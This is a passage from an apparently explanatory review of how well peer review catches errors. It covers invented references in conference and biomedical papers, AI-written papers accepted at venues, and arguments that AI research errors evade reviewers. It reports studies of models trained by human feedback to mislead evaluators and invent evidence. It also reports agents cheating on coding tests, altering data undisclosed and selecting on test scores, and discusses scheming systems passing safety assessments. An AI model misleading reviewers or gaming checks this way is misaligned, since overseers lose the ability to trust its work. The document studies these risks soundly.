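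*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers spent 109, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. That is enough time to read a medical paper closely but far too little to read an agent's code, which Queen and colleagues say can run to tens of thousands of lines. To read 20,000 lines in one hour, a participant in the code group would have had to skip the paper and read more than five lines a second. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different time limits, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would find with an extra hour.

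General seniority seems to be a poor guide to how well someone reviews. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Most of the characteristics examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict better reviews. However, the ratings measured the overall quality of a review, not the number of errors it identified.

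Knowledge of the specific question probably matters more. The physicist who noticed the made-up multiplier of 0.27 knew what each term in the formula should represent. Nguyen, who rejected the claim that no drift detector could exist, had co-written a paper on that problem. Journals can rarely find reviewers who know a topic this well, and an agent that chooses its own question may choose one that nobody has worked on.

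Reviewers differed in how much they knew about the errors beforehand. The BMJ reviewer who wrote the letter did not know that errors had been planted. The reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' trial had at least agreed to take part in a study, and the readers in the study by Cole and colleagues knew that their task was to find discrepancies. Detection rates did not rise with this awareness, but the papers and errors also differed, so this is weak evidence that a warning makes no difference. A warning could make people search harder, but it could also make them object more readily to things that are correct.

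Specific questions appear to help reviewers more than general alertness. One study tested whether reviewers noticed when reports of randomised trials left out essential details, such as the randomisation method, or switched the main outcome. Early-career researchers answered questions about each item in an online form, while other reviewers followed the journals' usual process.

| Items that reviewers marked as inadequate | Usual peer review | Early-career researchers with the form |
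|---|---|---|
| Items that really were inadequate | 19% | 84% |
| Items that were adequate (false alarms) | 20% | 37% |

In the usual process, reviewers were no more likely to object to a bad item than to a good one. The form raised the detection rate by 65 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 17, so it did much more than make reviewers quicker to object. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the usual reviewers, who weren't asked to judge every item. A list of standard items is also better for finding missing details than wrong calculations, which it wouldn't mention.

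Reminding reviewers to check something is much less effective than requiring someone to fill in a form. Cochrane combined two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on a reporting checklist. The reminders had little or no effect on how completely the papers reported those items. The trials measured the papers, not what the reviewers noticed, so the result could be partly due to authors ignoring good advice.

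A paper's result can affect how critically reviewers read it. Emerson and colleagues gave reviewers one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript with identical methods sections. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and rated the methods higher in the version with a positive result. If reviewers treat AI-generated papers the same way, an agent that inflates its results will also face a more lenient review.

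## Errors that passed review into the published literature

Outside controlled trials, researchers can count the errors that reviewers missed only if someone can confirm them afterwards. A wrong analysis may take an expert days to confirm, but Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem point out in *Phantom References* (2026) that a reference either leads to a real work by the named authors or doesn't. Invented references are therefore the clearest evidence of what reviewers miss.

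### The check of NeurIPS 2025

In January 2026, the company GPTZero published a list of 100 invented references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted for its 2025 conference. It had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with software that searches the web and academic databases for each reference. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that a member of the company's machine-learning team then checked every reference the software had flagged. The company's own report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% of the papers scanned in either case. At least three reviewers had assessed each affected paper.

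Shmatko and colleagues counted invented authors, titles and identifiers, as well as blends of several real sources. They did not count misspellings, dead links or missing page numbers, which people also produce. Some of the errors they counted are conspicuous. One paper has two references whose author is "Firstname Lastname", and another credits a real article to John Doe and Jane Smith. But according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, at least 29 of the 100 included an identifier or link that belongs to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it could land on a genuine article and look no further.

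GPTZero sells the citation checker it used and presents the results as a reason to buy it, so it benefits from a high count. But it published each reference with the reason for listing it, and anyone can repeat the search. One team whose paper was listed replied that a mistake had occurred when the reference was generated, and supplied the correct one, a real paper with a different title and partly different authors.

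The NeurIPS board made a similar point in its response, which Goldman prints. It said the papers' content is "not necessarily invalidated", because an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked for a formatted reference. The board also said it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but these references still passed review.

The check still doesn't give a detection rate, because GPTZero scanned only accepted papers. Suppose a share *s* of all submissions contained invented references, and reviewers rejected a share *d* of those for that reason but otherwise treated them like any other submission. The share among accepted papers would then be roughly:

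s × (1 − d)

A result of 1.1% would mean that reviewers caught none of the affected papers if *s* was 1.1%, and half of them if *s* was 2.2%. Even scanning the rejected papers might not show whether reviewers caught the errors, because authors who don't check their references may also write weaker papers that reviewers reject for other reasons.

### Higher counts at computing conferences

The 1% figure is a minimum, because Shmatko and colleagues write that they found hundreds of such references but list only 100. Russinovich and colleagues built a checker that looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. They counted a reference only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong. About one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 had at least two likely invented references, and the rate was similar at USENIX Security, a computer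 security conference. That is about five times GPTZero's share, even though Russinovich and colleagues counted only papers with at least two invented references and GPTZero counted papers with one. Some of the difference may come from false alarms, because Russinovich and colleagues call these references "likely" inventions, whereas people at GPTZero confirmed each one on its list.

Automated checks can produce many false alarms. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference that matched nothing in its databases. They checked these papers by hand and confirmed an invented reference in only 295, or 10%. Many of the others were flagged because the software had misread a reference.

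The confirmed cases rose from 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the three conferences held in 2025, the share was 3.7% overall and 3.3% among main-conference papers, so the problem extended beyond workshops, the smaller events attached to a conference. Sakai and colleagues consider their counts a lower bound because they checked only references that mentioned the ACL conferences or arXiv, which hosts papers whether or not they have been reviewed, and because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

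*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in computing education research. Most of the suspicious references were valid variants or ordinary mistakes, but 30 were invented, and these appeared in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026, 2.3% of papers contained at least one invented reference.

Reviewers miss invented references largely because checking every reference takes too long. The median paper in the study by Sakai and colleagues has 39 references. If looking one up takes two minutes, checking the whole list takes 78 minutes, about two thirds of the time that reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent on an entire paper. If one of the 39 is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 13% chance (5/39) of finding it, and three reviewers who each do this independently have a 34% chance. Most affected papers contain only one or two invented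 references, so a sample of five will usually miss them.

Reviewers also neglected references long before language models existed. The biomedical study described next cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, though most of the faulty references presumably pointed to real papers.

### An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers

The largest count of fabricated citations comes from a letter that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in The Lancet in May 2026. They examined papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports totals of 2,471,758 papers and about 125.6 million references. Of these references, 97.1 million had a PubMed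 identifier, a number that should lead to the cited article's record.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a software check of 97.1 million references. For each one, the software retrieved the record that the reference's identifier pointed to and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two differed, and filters hadn't dismissed the mismatch as a likely false alarm, the software searched for the cited work in four databases. If it found the work, it recorded a wrong identifier, and if it found nothing, it recorded a fabricated reference. It counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

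| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Topaz and colleagues inferred the role of AI from timing. Fabricated references stayed at about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb steeply in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and biomedical papers take roughly 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the team expected papers written with AI to appear from mid-2024. This reasoning is a little loose, because a paper written with a model in late 2022 could have appeared by mid-2023, when the rate was still flat. The timing fits only if researchers took about another year to adopt the tools widely, which is plausible.

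The researchers acknowledge that they could not determine the cause. Besides AI, they mention changes in how the archive indexes journals and growth in paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in 2025 that together contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can also use AI, so the paper-mill and AI explanations overlap. If the causes other than AI had stayed at their 2023 level, they would account for only about 7% of the early 2026 rate (4 of 56.9).

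An invented reference in a single paper is weaker evidence because, as Sakai and colleagues warn, the authors may have copied it from a search engine, a reference manager or another paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* suggests that one of the NeurIPS references came from an error in a model's training data, because it had already appeared in the preprint of "another paper". But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper have nearly the same title, so they are probably two versions of one paper, and the authors may have carried over their own mistake.

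In *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (2026), Rock-Torcivia reports that Topaz called the counts "conservative underestimates". The main reason is probably that the audit excluded the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit included an invented reference only if it carried the identifier of a different publication. The researchers estimated that 91% of their detections were correct, but they didn't estimate how many fabricated references the software missed.

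Other features of the audit could make the rate too high. If 91% of the detections were correct, around 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz also told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references were concentrated among large open-access publishers, so the rate may be lower in subscription journals, which the audit mostly excluded. In the same article, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane objected that the letter gives too little detail about its methods for readers to judge them.

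The differences in method make it hard to compare fields:

| Papers | Share affected | What counts as affected |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (Shmatko and colleagues) | about 1% | At least one invented reference, confirmed by hand |
| NeurIPS 2025 (Russinovich and colleagues) | about 5% | At least two likely inventions |
| EMNLP 2025 (Sakai and colleagues) | 3.7% | At least one, confirmed by hand |
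| SIGCSE TS 2026 (*Testing Our Foundations*) | 2.3% | At least one, confirmed by hand |
| Biomedical papers, early 2026 (Topaz and colleagues) | 0.36% | At least one, among references with a PubMed identifier |

Medical authors may use AI less for writing, and the audit could not detect many of the invented references that a hand search would find, so the last row doesn't show that medical reviewers are more careful than computer science reviewers. Nature (2026) attempted a broader estimate with Grounded AI, which makes a citation checker, by checking more than 4,000 publications from 2025 at five large publishers. According to Retraction Watch, Nature concluded that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid references generated by AI.

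### Few corrections after publication

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references in the biomedical audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). They had corrected or retracted the other 1.6%, about 45 papers. Rock-Torcivia adds that no paper was retracted because of its fabricated references, and none of the corrections dealt with them.

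Most of the affected papers were probably less than two years old at the time of the audit in February 2026, so publishers had not had long to react, and nobody had yet given them a list. Even so, judging peer review by later corrections would have missed all 4,046 of these errors.

Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the invented works, and that some of these works appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. The affected papers include 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews.

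Experts disagree about when journals should retract papers with hallucinated references. In a commentary published with the audit, former medical journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue that journals should retract any paper with one, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz would retract a paper only if the references are central to its conclusions, and he prefers a correction when one or two are incidental. Papers with one or two fabricated references make up 91% of those affected, and most of them would stay in the literature under his rule.

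### AI-written papers that reviewers accepted

Reviewers have also accepted whole papers written largely by AI systems, and Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, where the reviewers did not know which papers an AI had written. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. In the second, Intology says that ACL 2025 accepted a paper by its system, Zochi, for the main proceedings.

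Yamada and colleagues had checked the code behind their manuscripts before submitting them. People helped to prepare Zochi's manuscript, reviewed it internally and took part in answering the reviewers' objections. The conference's reviewers never saw any errors that people had already removed, so the manuscript's acceptance is little evidence of how reviewers would treat the system's unedited work.

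Luo and colleagues later tested The AI Scientist v2 and found faults that may not be visible in a manuscript, including undisclosed changes to the data and selection based on test scores. They used different tasks, so their tests don't prove that the workshop paper had the same faults, but its reviewers could not have ruled them out by reading it.

An acceptance also means little without the number of failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and report only the successes. Suppose each of a system's papers has a 5% chance of acceptance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* papers gets in is:

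1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 64% for 20 papers and 92% for 50. Kong and colleagues cite a cost of $15 per paper for the original AI Scientist, so generating 50 would cost $750. A press release about the one accepted paper would be the same whether the developer had submitted one paper or 50.

Yamada and colleagues disclosed how many manuscripts they submitted, which makes their result more informative. But one acceptance out of three is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%, and that rate would apply only to manuscripts that people had checked first.

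Luck in the choice of reviewers adds further uncertainty. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Reviewers are therefore likely to accept a few AI-written papers even if most such papers are poor.

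### From invented references to wrong results

The counts of invented references show that reviewers did not check references, but they don't measure how well reviewers checked anything else. A reviewer with two hours may sensibly skip the reference list and spend the time on the method, where an error would do more damage. Such a reviewer would miss every invented reference, even one to "Firstname Lastname", and still catch some wrong results.

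The counts also don't measure how many of the affected papers reached wrong conclusions. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that GPTZero's investigation left open whether the NeurIPS papers contain invented facts as well as invented sources. Finding out would require checking the papers' facts, which takes far more work than looking up titles. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that about half of the affected papers were probably written by AI or with a lot of help from it. But his estimate relies on AI-text detection software, which is less reliable than searching for a reference, and an AI-written paper can still be correct.

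Invented references can do more harm in a review article, where the cited studies are the evidence, than in an experimental paper, where a reference may only back up a remark in the introduction and could be deleted without changing the result. The worst case in the biomedical audit was a paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine after an operation. Of the 30 references checked, 18 were fabricated, and these fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other types of article.

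Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete references to real papers are a bigger problem than fabricated ones. A database search can't detect these errors because the cited paper exists. Somebody has to read the paper and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

Invented references may also become a less reliable sign of other errors over time. Russinovich and colleagues report that their check cost about $0.04 per paper in one scan of a whole conference, so checking all 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS would cost little more than $200. Authors can run the same check before they submit, and developers can build it into research agents. Invented references could then almost disappear from published papers while the number of wrong results stayed the same.

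## Why AI errors may be harder for people to spot

Programs can check references more easily than they can check most research results, so developers may have to rely on people's judgement to train research agents. If they train agents to avoid the errors that people notice, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that people miss.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives five reasons to expect reviewers to miss more in AI-generated research than in human research, one of which is that AI errors may be harder for people to spot. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It assumes that the agents doing this research are not scheming, meaning that none covertly pursues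 a goal of its own. The errors are therefore unintended, although the agents may still engage in reward hacking.

### The argument in five steps

1. Before releasing a new AI system, developers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the system is scheming. They should release it only if the estimate is low and they have good reason to trust it.
2. The assessment depends on judgements that people tend to get wrong in consistent ways. The research behind it will therefore contain errors that nobody detects, whether people or agents do the work.
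3. Agents' errors are harder to detect than human ones.
4. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. In alignment research, developers may release a dangerous system before that happens.
5. Agents must therefore make these judgements well the first time. Developers can't train them to do so simply by rewarding human approval, because people also approve of wrong answers.

The second step relies on the idea of a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success, unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem, where the criteria are clear and experts reliably agree on the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is "systematically flawed". An example is deciding what a set of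 experiments implies about how a system will behave elsewhere.

Bowkis and colleagues take their evidence of flawed judgement from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Cases like this show that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often that happens. How hard an error is to spot also depends on the reviewer's expertise. A reviewer new to drift detectors might have accepted the sweeping claim that Nguyen rejected.

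### How training can select for errors that people miss

Training an AI system for human approval can make its remaining errors harder to spot. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers notice 30 and miss 70, roughly as in the medical trials. Suppose also that training the agent on the reviewers' verdicts removes 90% of the errors they notice but only 10% of those they miss, because the verdicts contain no information about errors that nobody saw.

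| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers notice | 30 | 3 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 70 | 63 |
| Total | 100 | 66 |
| Escape rate | 70% | 95% |

The papers now contain a third fewer errors, and the reviewer misses slightly fewer. But a reviewer who used to find 30 errors and now finds three could easily conclude that the agent has become ten times as reliable. Anyone who still assumed a detection rate of 30% would estimate that the papers contain ten errors, when they contain 66. And if the agent now writes 12% more papers, the reviewer misses more errors in total than before.

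The percentages are invented, but the escape rate rises whenever training removes a larger share of the noticeable errors than of the others. Training could also disguise errors instead of removing them. If more than seven of the 27 noticeable errors that disappeared had instead become ones that reviewers miss, more errors would escape than before training, even with the same number of papers.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

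*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for errors disguised in this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a language model for outputs that people approve of. A second model, called the reward model, usually predicts that approval.

The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge whether outputs from before and after the training were correct. For the questions, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

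| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, the outputs were hardly more often correct. People put in no less effort than before, and they spent slightly more time on the programs. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tried. One of its programs passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far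 less often.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages short. In about 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passages. The question-answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

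Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

The critique also appeared as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, which includes a reply from the original team. They argue that the missing passages are realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either. They add that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

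The experiment now looks like poor evidence about well-designed training. It is more relevant when a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't check the answer it gives. A research agent usually has its data, so it is often better able to find the right answer than Wen and colleagues' model was. But a grader who sees only a manuscript is about as poorly placed to check the answer as a reward model that can't see the passage.

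More recently, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Combining several remedies, including a reward that took alignment into account, made the models both less misaligned and more persuasive. Neither experiment involved research papers. The closest case is Jr. AI Scientist, where an AI reviewer gave higher scores to manuscripts with more fabrication, but no one used those scores for training.

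### Four other reasons

Agents may also make mistakes that people would not make, and reviewers may not think to look for these. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. In a real case, DiscoveryAgent sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, a mistake few biologists would make and few reviewers would check for. However, some unfamiliar mistakes, such as a reference to "Firstname Lastname", are easier to spot than human ones.

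Agents' errors may also be more alike. When two scientists with different training disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake, and the disagreement prompts someone to look for it. Copies of one language model share their training and may all make the same mistake. Using different models provides some protection, since Litvak found that the errors caught by different AI reviewers were only partly correlated. But GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of Claude Opus 4.8's failures in the shadow evaluation.

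A large volume of research pressures reviewers to hurry. It also makes shared faults harder to trace, because an assessment based on 1,000 papers can contain far more hidden connections than one based on ten.

Finally, future systems may produce arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers could then miss an error even with unlimited time and a complete record. Experiments on current research agents can provide little evidence about this problem, because it concerns systems much more capable than people.

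### Automation bias

A reviewer who trusts an AI system may also miss errors that would otherwise be easy to notice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of this bias, following incorrect advice and missing problems that the system did not flag.

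*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on the first form. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
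|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. The conditions were also artificial, because the researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong.

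People seem to defer to chatbots similarly. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls uncritical acceptance of a chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender". In its experiments with reasoning problems, participants accepted 93% of the correct AI answers and 80% of the wrong ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that access to the chatbot made people more confident even when its advice was wrong. Participants who enjoy thinking hard rejected more of the wrong answers, so scientists may be somewhat less prone to cognitive surrender.

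The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks suited to their field. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker effects.

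A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the assessment, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed if the assessment was wrong.

In a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. BMJ reviewers caught a similar share of the major errors in human-written papers. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the similar rates are a reason to doubt that AI authorship alone makes people much worse at finding errors.

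Automation bias may be a serious problem in research because research takes so much effort to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify.

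*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer could similarly read the research question first and write down which comparisons a convincing study would need. The AI's explanations help mainly when checking its answer is easier than solving the problem, and in research it often isn't.

### Why safety research is especially exposed

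Most research on making AI more capable gives quick feedback, because developers can train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off in which the most direct feedback is often the least safe. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, experiments on deliberately flawed models and analysis of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge what these measures imply about the system's behaviour after release, and that judgement is hard to supervise.

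Sound results can still add up to a false conclusion. Suppose developers start with even odds that a new system is scheming. Ten papers each report a reassuring result that is three times as likely for a safe system as for a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, to about 1 in 59,000.

But suppose all ten papers rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming system would produce the same results as a safe one. The odds of scheming then fall only to about 1 in 10, which is a probability of 9%:

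0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09

More papers based on the same theory would barely change this figure. A reviewer could check all ten papers, find that each reports its results correctly, and still accept an assessment that understates the risk by a factor of more than 5,000.

A commenter in an online discussion, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compares this with the pricing of structured credit before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated the correlations between risks using data from a period when house prices had only risen. The models were reasonable for that period, but they failed together when prices fell.

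Physicists could abandon the aether after a failed prediction, and their mistake had done no serious harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues fear that developers will discover an error in a safety assessment only after they release a scheming system. In the plan they criticise, each generation of agents provides the evidence that the next one is safe, so that system might also be helping to assess its successor, and one wrong assessment could undermine all the later ones.

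Errors are harder to spot in some kinds of alignment research than in others. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much of this research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Another commenter in the online discussion, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thinks developers can partly replace overall judgement with measurement by listing the situations that matter and testing behaviour in each. The commenter concedes that this does not solve the problem of combining correlated evidence. Errors therefore seem hardest to spot in the final assessment, and easier to spot in single experiments that others can repeat.

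### Objections and missing tests

Bowkis and colleagues grant that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They worry about harder tasks, where models already misbehave more often, for instance by cheating on coding tests they can't pass honestly. But even errors that are easy to catch, such as DiscoveryAgent's false gene families, go unnoticed if nobody looks in the right place.

AI work can also leave a fuller record than human work, because the software around an agent can save every command and output, while a scientist rarely writes down every discarded analysis. The record is useful only if people can navigate it. One participant in the online discussion had been building an interface with one-click scripts for rerunning experiments and a display of assumptions shared across several projects. It had not yet worked well enough to replace the participant's usual way of working.

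Human research also has many of these flaws. The errors in the BMJ trials were in papers written by people, and as Gusev and Bernal Neira note, many published findings do not replicate. Bowkis and colleagues agree, so their argument depends on whether AI-generated research contains more undetected errors than human research after equally careful review. None of the experiments described so far answers that question. Answering it would require reviewers to check both kinds of work without knowing which is which, followed by a much more thorough search for the errors they missed.

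Bowkis and colleagues present an argument and report no experiments of their own. Of the five reasons they give, optimisation for approval has the most direct experimental support, but the main experiment has serious flaws. The evidence on correlation comes mostly from AI reviewers, not from agents doing research. There are examples of unfamiliar mistakes, but no data on how often they occur. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

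Stronger models may simply make fewer errors, but fewer errors in drafts need not mean fewer after review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs the time spent checking a draft against the cost of a missed error. In his example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with it later if nobody finds it. Checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error is above this threshold:

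5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the worker saves time but lets through as many errors. This result depends on a simple assumption about how people search for errors and on the worker knowing the true error rate. A worker who believed the rate was 1% when it was 10% would check for less than a minute and let through 8.5%.

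Lijo tested how understating the error rate affected an AI reviewer that checked figures in financial briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may behave differently.

A commenter in the online discussion expects readers to know that AI-generated research contains hidden errors and to give it less weight, so a million such papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand written by humans. The main harm would then be wasted research rather than false confidence. But readers have to know how much to discount the research, and the errors they find can be a poor guide if training has removed mostly the noticeable ones.

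## What AI reviewers catch and miss

An AI reviewer is a language model or agent that looks for errors in a paper, in code or in a research record. Conferences and journals have begun to use AI reviewers because the number of papers is growing faster than the number of qualified human reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, ran one on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting.

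The simplest AI reviewers read a manuscript once. Software converts the PDF into text and images, and the model receives these with an instruction to list every error, where it is and why it is wrong. The conversion can cause false alarms. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in pilot tests, badly converted equations led models to list formatting faults as mistakes in the paper. The researchers corrected the converted pages before the main test.

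An agent can do more because it can open files, search them and run code. Kim and colleagues gave their AI reviewers the manuscript, the supplementary files, the figures and any code the scientists had submitted. One agent, reviewing a paper on simulating the motion of molecules, quoted the sentence that describes the central calculation, found the matching line of code, and noticed that the code passed its input unchecked to a standard library routine. According to the routine's documentation, some inputs make it fail. The agent reported that it had tried such an input and that the program had crashed. Few human reviewers check code this thoroughly, and most of those in Hicsonmez and colleagues' sample never mentioned the code.

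### Detection rates from 21% to 71%

Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 papers in ten fields, dated 2024 or later. The papers contained 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged, 59 of which led to a correction and 32 to a retraction or withdrawal. The test excludes errors that a reader could find only with outside data or code. The researchers reported results for ten models in May 2025.

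The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. No other model found more than 10.1%. Which model did better depended on the kind of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found less than 5% of the faulty equations and proofs but 44.4% of the duplicated images.

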